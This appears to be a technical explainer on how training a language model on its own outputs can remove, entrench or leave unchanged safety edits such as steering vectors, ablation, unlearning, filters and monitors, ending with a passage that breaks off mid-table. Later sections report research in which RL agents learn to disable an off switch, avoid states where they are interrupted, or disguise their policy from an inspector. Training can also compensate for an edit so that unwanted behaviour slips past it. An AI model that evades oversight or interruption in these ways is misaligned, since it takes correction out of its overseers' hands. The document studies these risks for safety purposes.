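# Training on the outputs of a safety-edited model: when it removes the edit

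## Safety edits and the training loop they end up in

A safety edit is a change that developers make to a trained language model, or to how its outputs are handled, to suppress or add a behaviour. Developers can apply many such edits to a model already in service, which is much of their appeal. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for this purpose and gives the usual reason for wanting one, that taking a live model down to retrain it would disrupt everyone who depends on it. But developers often train models on text that models wrote, and training on an edited model's text can cancel the edit, make it permanent, or leave it unchanged.

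Suppose a company's chat model flatters its users. Engineers find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with flattery, and they add code that pushes the activations the opposite way whenever the model answers. The flattery mostly stops. The company keeps collecting conversations and, a few months later, trains the model further on the ones users rated highly, with the code switched off. The new version might not flatter, because it learned from conversations with hardly any flattery in them. But it may still flatter, either because users gave their best ratings to the little flattery that got through or because the conversations had too little effect on the habit to remove it.

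OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real example of such a loop. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The metaphors became more common in the model's outputs, OpenAI used model-written outputs as examples for further training, and the habit grew, including in conversations where nobody had chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. The instruction suppresses the metaphors in Codex's answers but doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone who trained on Codex transcripts would face the same question as the company with the flattering model.

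### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | Acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations | Adds a fixed vector that strengthens or weakens a behaviour |
| Ablation | Activations, or the weights that write to them | Removes one direction |
| Unlearning | Weights | Trains the model to do badly at a chosen capability |
| Output filter | Outputs | Blocks or discards text that a classifier judges unacceptable |
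| Monitor | Nothing: it reads outputs or activations | Raises a flag for a person or another program to act on |

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, and after the last layer the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token. These running values are called activations, and they differ for every input. The weights are the stored numbers that determine what each layer adds, and only training or a deliberate edit changes them.

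Steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the input:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength; a negative $\alpha$ weakens the behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) finds $v$ by running the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour and prompts that do not, recording the activations at the end of the user's turn, and subtracting one set's average from the other's.

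Ablation measures how much of a direction the activation contains and takes out that amount:

$$h' = h - d\,(d^\top h)$$

The vector $d$ has length 1, and $d^\top h$ is the size of the component of $h$ along it. To see how ablation and steering differ, let $d = (1, 0)$ and take two tokens with activations $(3, 4)$ and $(0.5, 4)$. Ablation turns both into $(0, 4)$. Steering with $v = d$ and $\alpha = -2$ subtracts 2 from the first number of each, giving $(1, 4)$ and $(-1.5, 4)$, so it removes only part of the first token's component and overshoots zero on the second. Engineers usually ablate at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects a single direction out of all 80 layers of a model, because after an ablation at one layer, later layers can add the component back.

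Unlearning changes the weights by further training. It needs a forget set, with examples of the capability to remove, and a retain set, with examples of what the model should keep. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses three methods. Gradient Difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Maximizing Entropy pushes the predictions on the forget set towards uniform, as if the model were guessing. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction for inputs from the forget set, and keeps them near their old values for other inputs. Lee and colleagues regard existing unlearning methods as suppressing a capability without removing it, so the capability could relapse, meaning that it returns after further training.

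An output filter acts on the model's text and leaves the model itself unchanged. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a typical one, a second model that scores a response as it streams to the user. A filter that scores only the response can be evaded, because a user can ask for an answer in riddles or code words that look innocent without the question. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates the response together with the prompt.

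A monitor doesn't need to be able to block anything. It may read the text, or it may be a probe, a small classifier that converts a weighted sum of the model's activations into a probability. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that flag reward hacking, which is collecting reward by cheating on the task. A monitor also acts as a filter when its output is used to block answers. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe that uses little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more, which can stop the answer. A developer can also use the same flag in training, either to drop the flagged output from the update (screening) or to lower its reward (a penalty).

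### Writing an edit into the weights

An ablation can move from the activations into the weights with no loss. Take a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream. For an input $z$ it adds $Wz$. Removing the direction $d$ from that contribution gives

$$Wz - d\,d^\top W z = (W - d\,d^\top W)\,z = W'z$$

so an engineer can compute $W'$ once, store it in place of $W$, and delete the code that edited the activations. The appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) spells out the condition for this to be exact. The stream that arrives at each layer must already have no component along $d$, and it has none if the engineer has edited every earlier matrix that writes to it. In practice Glass and colleagues list the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention block and the output matrix of each feed-forward block. They also scale the edit, using $W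 - a\,d\,d^\top W$ with $a$ between 0 and 1 to weaken a behaviour without removing it.

A steering vector does not fit into the same matrix. It would require some $W'$ with $W'z = Wz + \alpha v$ for every input $z$, but at $z = 0$ the left side is zero and the right side is $\alpha v$, so no such matrix exists. Glass and colleagues conclude that a constant offset cannot go into the weights, whereas *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for putting it there permanently. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because many layers compute $Wz + b$, where the bias $b$ is a stored vector that does not depend on the input, and $\alpha v$ fits into $b$ exactly. The method of Li and colleagues shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. These shifts add up to one constant vector per layer, which becomes the bias of the attention output. If an architecture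 has no bias there, the engineer has to add one.

The limitation also applies to training. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, contrasts a steering vector with the simplest possible change to a weight matrix. Both add a fixed direction, but the amount added by the matrix change depends on the input. An update that changes only matrices can therefore closely match a steering vector's effect on the training inputs, but it isn't guaranteed to have the same effect on other inputs.

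### One round of training

Training a model on its own text proceeds in rounds. In the sampling pass, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences, a program that checks the results, or a user then scores the answers. In the update pass, the training software runs the answers through the model again, computes a loss and changes the weights to lower it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same outline of the method in its title.

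The sampling pass and the update pass are usually separate programs. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers, a different engine computes the gradients, and both load the same weights. An ablation in the weights is therefore present in both passes, while steering code in the inference engine is absent from the update pass unless someone installs it there too.

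Supervised fine-tuning has the simplest update. It raises the probability of every token in a set of example texts by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, which the literature calls the policy. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning multiplies this sum by an advantage $A$, a measure of how much better the answer scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Fine-tuning on an edited model's outputs is then the special case in which every answer that stays in the data has an advantage of 1 and every discarded answer has 0. Someone who merely deletes bad conversations before fine-tuning is already shaping what the model learns, and the general name for this is selection.

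Two policy-gradient algorithms appear often in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the advantage using a second network, the value model, which predicts the expected reward. PPO also caps the benefit of moving any token's probability away from its old value in one round, so that a single batch cannot change the model much.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, so four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

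If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, a weakness that *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses. Similarly, when an edit keeps flattery out of every sampled answer, flattery cannot cause any difference in reward, so the update gets no direct information about it. In training from human feedback, developers also commonly add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The reference model is another copy of the model, and whether it carries the edit can also influence training.

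In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), either from the teacher's texts or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The student may be a fresh network or a same-start student, which begins from the teacher's own weights or from the weights that developers modified to make the teacher. The flattery example uses a same-start student, since the teacher is the steered model and the student is the same model without the steering.

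### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the model being trained has just generated them, and off-policy when they come from another model or an older version. In distillation, according to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), the only difference is which model generates the text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define on-policy distillation as a teacher's guidance on text the student generated. PPO and GRPO generate fresh answers, train on them and discard them, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes PPO as slightly off-policy because it takes several gradient steps on each batch. Months-old conversations are clearly off-policy.

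An edit blurs the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample answers from a model under a steering vector at several strengths, then update the same model without the vector. They call this on-policy because the model writes every answer itself. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) sets a stricter standard, by which the sampler and the trainer should give every sampled token the same probability. The steered answers don't meet this standard because the vector changed the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also warn that too strong a contrast between steered and unsteered sampling could cause off-policy problems.

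Some pipelines correct for differences between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities by weighting each token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Engineers introduced this correction for small numerical differences between the two engines, but it would also act on an edit applied only to the sampler, reducing the weight of tokens that the edit made more common. For example, if steering raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5, the token counts for a tenth of its normal weight.

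### Three things that can happen to the edit

In compensation, the weights change so that the behaviour returns while the edit is still in place. The edit still pushes against flattery, but the model flatters by some route that the edit does not block. Glass and colleagues discuss this kind of recovery in models that carry an edit in their weights.

In absorption, training changes the weights so that the model behaves as if the edit were applied, even after someone switches the edit off. Zhang and colleagues want this outcome, so that the model no longer needs its steering vector. Absorption can also happen by accident, which is unwelcome if the edit was a temporary patch or had side effects that nobody meant to keep.

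The remaining possibility is that training doesn't change how much the model flatters with the edit off, and the edit still reduces flattery by as much as before.

These definitions suit steering best, because steering can be turned off. A filter can be too. For a filter, compensation means that the model produces outputs that get past the classifier, and absorption means that it stops producing the unwanted text even without the filter. Unlearning and ablation in the weights can't be turned off, so the edited model has nothing left to absorb, and the question is whether the suppression lasts. A student trained on the model's outputs may still pick up the edit.

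Whether training compensates for the edit or absorbs it depends on when the edit is on and what the scores reward. Suppose engineers use a vector to suppress flattery. If they leave it on during both sampling and the training pass, and users reward flattery, any weight change that gets flattery past the vector earns reward, which creates pressure towards compensation. If the vector is on only during sampling, and the scores don't depend on flattery, training pushes the weights to give unflattering text high probability without the vector, which is pressure towards absorption. If the vector is on in both passes and the scores don't depend on flattery, there is little pressure to change the habit in either direction.

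## Working out what the update does to the edit

In a small enough model, a reader can calculate by hand how strong the pressures towards compensation and absorption are. The example below is an illustration, not a result from any paper.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, a flattering one and a plain one, and gives the flattering one with probability

$$p = \sigma(w + s), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

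The sum $w + s$ is a logit, a number that $\sigma$ converts into a probability. Training can change $w$, which starts at 0. The safety edit $s$ is −3 when on and 0 when off. Before training, the model flatters 50% of the time without the edit and 4.7% of the time with it.

### Copying answers without selection

Take fine-tuning on every answer that the model gives, with no scoring. Let $p_s$ be the share of sampled answers that flatter, and $p_u$ the probability of flattery that the training software computes in the update pass. Each flattering answer pushes $w$ up by an amount proportional to $1 - p_u$, and each plain answer pushes it down in proportion to $p_u$. The average push is

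$$p_s(1 - p_u) - (1 - p_s)\,p_u = p_s - p_u$$

so training moves $w$ until the update pass gives flattery the same probability as it has in the data. If the model generates the data once and then trains until $w$ stops moving, the four possible arrangements end like this:

| Edit while sampling | Edit in the update | Flattery in the data | Final $w$ | Flattery afterwards, edit on | Flattery afterwards, edit off |
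|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 50% | 0 | 4.7% | 50% |
| On | On | 4.7% | 0 | 4.7% | 50% |
| On | Off | 4.7% | −3 | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| Off | On | 50% | +3 | 50% | 95% |

When the edit is on in both passes, $p_s$ and $p_u$ are both 4.7%, so the average push is zero. Training a model on its own outputs therefore does not by itself remove an edit.

If the edit is on only during sampling, the update pass starts at 50% flattery and the data contain 4.7%, so $w$ falls to −3, which is absorption. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs as matching the student's distribution to the teacher's, and here the edited model is the teacher. If someone leaves the edit on after training, it adds to the absorbed change, so the model's logit is −6 and it flatters 0.25% of the time. The effect keeps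 growing if the model generates fresh data with the edit on in every round, because the second round's data contain only 0.25% flattery and take $w$ to −6, and the third round takes it to −9.

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on steered answers and applied one fixed steering vector to successive checkpoints. The vector was meant to make explanations more expert, and the steered answers became more expert at later checkpoints. This is consistent with the learned shift adding to the vector's effect, but their reward also favoured expert explanations, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

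When the edit is on only during the update and the data come from the unedited model, $w$ rises to +3, which compensates for the edit. The model then flatters half the time with the edit on, as the unedited model does, and 95% of the time with it off. Adding a vector for the unwanted trait during the update lowers $w$ instead, which is the idea behind preventative steering.

If the vector already supplies the behaviour in the data, the weights don't need to change to fit them. For example, if 95% of the training examples are flattering and the update pass runs with $s = +3$, $p_u$ starts at 95% and $w$ stays at 0. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in real models. The researchers fine-tuned on reference answers while a vector steered the activations towards those answers. This training changed the activations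 in a direction nearly at right angles to the vector, whereas ordinary fine-tuning moved them partly along it.

### When self-imitation has no average effect

The zero for an edit that is on in both passes doesn't depend on there being only two answers. For a model with any number of outputs, the average gradient on its own samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\nabla \log p(y)] = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla p(y)}{p(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

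because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each round the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. They tracked the entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens. Their standard loop trained on each answer twice and used top-p sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens. In that loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). When they instead trained on each answer once and sampled from the full distribution, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. They ran this version with only one random seed, but the result agrees with the formula.

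Even in that version, the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions drifted. So an unchanged result on the sampled answers doesn't guarantee that an edit still works as well as before on other kinds of prompt.

Real pipelines usually break the conditions for a zero average. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) lists three causes, which are weighting answers by length, biased decoding and filtering. When the edit is on in both passes, common decoding settings tend to entrench it. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%. In the two-answer example, the plain answer has a probability of 95.3% with the edit on, so it reaches the threshold alone and the model never samples flattery. The push on $w$ is then $0 - 0.047$, and training slowly and unintentionally writes the edit into the weights. In Sumit and colleagues' loop, the most likely token alone passed the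 95% threshold at 73% of steps, and at 90% after five rounds.

Lowering the sampling temperature has a milder effect of the same kind. According to *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), self-training at a temperature slightly below 1 is, to first order, the same as training the model to reduce its entropy. At a temperature of 0.9 the edited logit becomes −3.33, flattery makes up 3.4% of the samples, and the push is −0.013.

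The effect of length weighting depends on the trait. When training divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, and flattering answers are twice as long as plain ones, the push is $-p(1-p)/2$, which is against flattery. If flattering answers are half as long, the push is toward flattery.

Even when the average update is zero, individual updates can move the weights by chance. Huang and colleagues prove that under repeated self-imitation the weights form a martingale, so they wander without a preferred direction. They also prove that the model's expected entropy falls, provided entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. In the two-answer example, that condition holds only for logits between about −1.5 and 1.5, so it fails for an edited logit of −3. At that logit, the noise makes flattery slightly more common on average. For example, if half of the training runs ended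 with $w = 1$ and half with $w = -1$, the edited model would flatter 11.9% of the time in the first half and 1.8% in the second, for an average of 6.9%, up from 4.7%.

### Adding a reward for the trait

Now let flattering answers earn a reward that is higher by $D$. If the advantage that multiplies each answer's push is the reward minus the average reward, flattering answers get $D(1 - p_s)$ and plain ones get $-D\,p_s$, and the average push is

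$$p_s\,D(1-p_s)(1-p_u) + (1-p_s)\,D\,p_s\,p_u = D\,p_s(1-p_s)$$

The update-pass probability $p_u$ has dropped out, so the push is the same whether or not the edit is on in the update pass. For a given $D$, the push depends only on how often the sampled answers flatter. It is $0.25D$ if the edit is off while sampling and $0.045D$ if it is on, so sampling with the edit on removes more than four-fifths of the pressure to flatter. If $D$ is negative, meaning the reward penalises flattery, an edit that keeps flattery out of the samples also weakens the push away from flattery.

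Subtracting the average reward is essential to this result. Without that step the push is

$$D\,p_s(1-p_s) + \bar{r}\,(p_s - p_u)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. Fine-tuning on everything is the case with $D = 0$ and $\bar{r} = 1$. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, call the extra term a drift, since it can move the weights even when every answer earns the same reward. Subtracting the mean removes it. Reinforcement learning with a mean baseline therefore doesn't absorb an edit merely because the edit was on while sampling, as fine-tuning does.

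Some other part of the reward has to cause the absorption. Zhang and colleagues use a bonus proportional to the steering strength. They sample at strengths that are symmetric around zero, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. In the example, this means sampling half the answers with $s = 3$ and half with $s = -3$. Flattery then makes up 50% of the data, so copying alone would leave $w$ at 0, and any change in $w$ comes from the bonus.

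GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation weakens the edit's protection. If flattery is the only thing that affects the reward and the groups are large, the push becomes $\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)}$, which is 0.5 without the edit and 0.21 with it. $D$ cancels, so a very slight preference for flattery has as much effect as a strong one.

### Importance weights can undo the protection

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generates the answers and $\pi$ the policy in the update pass. When the two assign different probabilities, the developer has to choose which one to improve, as Aghajohari and colleagues explain. Weighting each answer by $\pi/\mu$ gives the gradient for improving $\pi$, and leaving the weight out gives an approximate gradient for improving $\mu$. If the edit is on only during sampling, $\mu$ is the edited model and $\pi$ is the unedited one.

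In the example, a flattering answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.047, or about 10.5, and a plain answer gets 0.5/0.953, or about 0.52. After weighting, flattery counts as half the data, and the push towards it rises from $0.045D$ to $0.25D$. The model learns to flatter as fast as it would without the edit. The same weights would also stop fine-tuning from absorbing the edit, because the weighted rate of flattery matches the 50% rate in the update pass.

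PPO and GRPO do not make this correction on their own. *TRIAGE* (2026) splits the exact weight into two factors. One is the ratio PPO already uses, between the trainer's current probabilities and its probabilities before the update. The other is the ratio between the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities, which is the only factor that includes the edit. Zhang and colleagues compute both probabilities in PPO's ratio without steering, so their update does not correct for the steering vector.

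*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several ways of adding the missing factor. It also warns that extreme ratios can destabilise training unless the pipeline clips them or rejects the samples. *AIS* (2026) describes a version that does little when the engines agree and approaches full correction when they disagree strongly. A pipeline using this version would correct most for the strongest edits.

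The choice between these treatments matters a lot for a safety edit. For the example, with an arbitrary threshold of 2, they give:

| Treatment of the gap between sampler and trainer | Push towards flattery |
|---|---|
| No correction | $0.045D$ |
| Full weights | $0.25D$ |
| Weights capped at 2 | $0.057D$ |
| Answers with weights above 2 rejected | $0.012D$ |

Capping keeps most of the protection, and rejection strengthens it, because the flattering answers are the ones with extreme weights.

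Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) use a capped weight of this kind in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*. They steer a model along several directions to get more varied attempts at maths problems, then update the unsteered model. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy was 30.3%, compared with 25.5% with ordinary GRPO. Turning the steering back on after training added only half a point, but steering also added almost nothing before training, so this isn't good evidence against a double dose.

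Weights can't restore an answer that the sampler never produces. According to *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026), when a sampler excludes some tokens completely, the correction is exact for the remaining tokens but recovers nothing from the excluded ones. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the edited model in the example produces no flattering answers, so there are none to weight or reward. The correction is also incomplete for long answers. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that most algorithms weight token by token and ignore the sampler's effect on the preceding text. If a steered model never opens with a compliment, the training data contain few of the sentences that would follow one, no matter how the pipeline weights the tokens.

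Aghajohari and colleagues prefer to improve the sampler. Their method records the sampler's activations and output logits and inserts them into the trainer's forward pass. If the sampler were steered, this would in effect turn the edit on in the update pass too. They tested the method on numerical mismatches and out-of-date weights, not on safety edits. In the test closest to a safety edit, they added a fixed random offset to the sampler's copy of the weights and trained on Countdown, a number puzzle. The offset barely affected training with their method, while a rival method stalled. If training can succeed despite a fixed offset in the sampler, it can probably also increase reward despite a fixed safety edit there.

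### How an edit starves the reward

The push $D\,p(1-p)$ almost vanishes when the trait is rare, and the rarer the edit makes the trait, the longer training takes to bring it back. The time to climb from a logit of $-a$ to 0 is

$$T = \int_{-a}^{0} \frac{dz}{\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))} = e^{a} + 2a - e^{-a}$$

in units of 1/(learning rate × $D$). From −3 the climb takes about 26 units, and from −6 about 415. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $D = 1$ that is 260 and 4,150 updates. Doubling the edit makes the delay sixteen times as long.

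The delay can hide changes in the weights. Suppose the edit of −3 stays on in both passes. After 10 units the model flatters 8.1% of the time, up only slightly from 4.7%, but with the edit off it would flatter 64% of the time. A model trained for the same 10 units without any edit would be at 87%, so the edit has slowed the learning but hasn't stopped it. After 26 units the model flatters half the time with the edit on and 95% of the time with it off.

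In practice the start is more abrupt than these averages suggest. GRPO has no signal to learn from until a group contains both a success and a failure, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates the waiting time in a two-response model much like this one. With eight answers per group, 32% of groups contain at least one flattering answer at a logit of −3, and 2% do at −6, so the first one takes 3 groups on average at −3 and 51 at −6. Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up the climb. With very large groups, the climb takes 8.5 units of 1/learning rate from −3 and 40 from −6. The speedup is much smaller with groups of eight, because so few of them contain any flattery.

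The same shortage holds back training on behaviour that developers want. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B questions with misleading hints, and it answered 23.6% correctly. Many groups had no correct answer, so the model had little to learn from under plain GRPO. Steering the model towards independent reasoning during sampling produced more correct answers to reward, and accuracy reached 64.2% after training. Chen and colleagues change the update instead. When all the answers in a group are wrong, they rank the answers by how closely their activations resemble those of correct answers, and use the ranking as an advantage.

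Starvation also occurs in networks that share weights across inputs. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) trained a digit classifier towards a wrong label for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then trained it on rewards for another 10,000. With ordinary policy gradients, longer training towards the wrong label left more errors at the end.

But starvation only causes a delay. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves, for a simple model that chooses among a fixed set of actions, that training reaches the best-rewarded action if every action starts with a nonzero probability. Steering and most other edits leave the unwanted behaviour with some probability, so they protect a model only when the training run is short compared with the delay.

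### What two answers leave out

Real models can flatter in many ways, not just the one in the example. Suppose there is a third answer, subtle flattery, with a logit of −2 that the edit doesn't touch. The edit reduces open flattery from 47% to 4% of answers, but it raises subtle flattery from 6% to 11%, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If both kinds earn the reward, the push on subtle flattery more than triples, from $0.030D$ to $0.096D$, making it almost three times the push on open flattery. So the edit weakens the reward's effect and also redirects it toward the form of flattery that the edit misses.

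More available answers can also lengthen the delay. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) shows that, for some problems, gradient ascent stays in a poor region for a number of steps proportional to the number of available actions. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, although only a few are usually plausible.

The single number $w$ stands in for billions of weights that many behaviours share. An update that moves the model away from flattery may also make it less polite or less willing to agree with a correct user, and the example can't predict these side effects. The example also treats every edit as a constant shift, which suits steering better than ablation. When code removes a direction from the activations during the update pass, the removal also blocks the gradient along that direction, so a reward for flattery can only act through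 other directions.

PPO and GRPO limit how far one round can raise a probability. This limit, called clipping, slows the return of a rare trait. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, flattery takes about 13 rounds to rise from 4.7% to 50%, and about 29 to reach 50% from 0.25%, however large the reward is.

A penalty for drifting from a reference model can either limit compensation or cause it. The usual penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the reference's. With the edit on in both passes, the push becomes

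$$p(1-p)\,\big[D - \beta\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $z = w + s$ is the edited model's logit and $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's. If the reference carries the edit too, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is −3, and the climb stops at $-3 + D/\beta$. If someone has loaded a reference without the edit, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is 0, and the penalty pushes $w$ towards +3 even when $D = 0$. A penalty that developers added for safety would then be cancelling the edit.

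It would do so slowly, because at $\beta = 0.005$, the value Chen and colleagues used, the push starts at 0.0007. The penalty also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, so a rare trait weakens it just as it weakens the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model that loses reward for errors learns to abstain from answering. In that study, changing $\beta$ a hundredfold changed the model's escape time by less than a factor of two.

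All of these calculations assume that the model sampled the text used in the update. That assumption fails when a supervisor replaces an output. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* that policy-gradient methods then typically leave the replaced steps out of the gradient.

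## When a supervisor or mask replaces the model's output

When a supervisor replaces a model's output, the training record contains an output the model did not choose. The replacement may be a safe action substituted for a dangerous one (an override) or a passage from another model. A mask has a similar effect because it sets the probability of forbidden actions or tokens to zero before sampling. In each case, the developer must decide whether the training update should treat the result as the model's own choice. Researchers studied this question in simple reinforcement-learning agents before it arose for language models.

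### Interruptions that an agent learns to avoid

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from this experience will stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

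Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as an event in the world. With some probability, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", instead of its own policy. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if the agent's own policy still converges to the one that would be best if there were no further interruptions. The agent needs to keep trying other actions, so the probability of interruption must stay below 1 during learning, though it may approach 1.

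They apply this definition to two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the agent takes $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

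The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action $a_{\text{next}}$ is the one the agent takes next, even if an interruption forces it.

Suppose an agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 per step by moving back and forth between two states. With $\gamma = 0.5$, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. Now suppose that an interruption in the second state forces a zero-reward action at least half the time. Moving is then worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns these lower values, so its agent stays put and never gets interrupted. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, so its agent still learns to move. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing $a_{\text{next}}$ from the agent's own policy even when an interruption forced a different action. They left open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can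 be made safe as easily.

### The virtual and the empirical policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this setting to any modification of an agent's actions. A standard decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount. Their modified-action version adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent has policy $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy, and they call the resulting behaviour the empirical policy:

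$$\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

For a mask, $\dot\pi(a \mid s)$ is $\pi(a \mid s)/Z$ if the mask allows $a$ and 0 if it doesn't, where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed actions. Because $P_A$ depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects a network's activations before letting it act.

An agent could escape modification in two ways. It could move towards states where modifications are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch, or change its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. Whether it learns to do either depends on what its algorithm optimises.

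Reward maximisation allows both. An evolution strategy, for instance, tries variations of the whole policy and favours those that get more reward. It uses only the total reward, which reflects the effects of all modifications, so any change to the policy that avoids a modification that lowers the reward counts as an improvement.

Q-learning leads to neither. The supervisor affects which actions the agent experiences, but $P_A$ does not appear in the target. When a supervisor replaces one action with another, the algorithm updates the table entry for the executed action. Langlois and Everitt prove that the table converges to the values of a world without modifications, provided that every action keeps occurring in every state.

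Sarsa has two possible versions in this setting. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in its target from the virtual policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair, and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, so its values include the effect of future modifications. But it chooses the current action with the highest value, as if that action could not be replaced. It therefore learns to avoid states where its actions are likely to be modified, but not to disguise its policy. For some environments, its equations have no solution.

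These results contradict an earlier explanation. Orseau and Armstrong attributed Sarsa's problem to on-policy learning, as did later researchers who compared it with Q-learning in small grid worlds. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it learns the same policy as off-policy Q-learning. Evolution strategies and Empirical Sarsa are both on-policy, yet they respond differently to modification. A better predictor of how an algorithm responds is whether the quantity it optimises includes what the supervisor will do.

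### What the agents did

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first took a detour to disable the off switch. In the other, the agent could step on a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which 90% of its actions were random and mostly led away from the goal. They used another environment to test oversight by simulation.

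| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Under simulated oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available | No | Yes | Exploits openly, gets stopped |
| Virtual Sarsa | From the virtual policy | No | Yes | Exploits openly, gets stopped |
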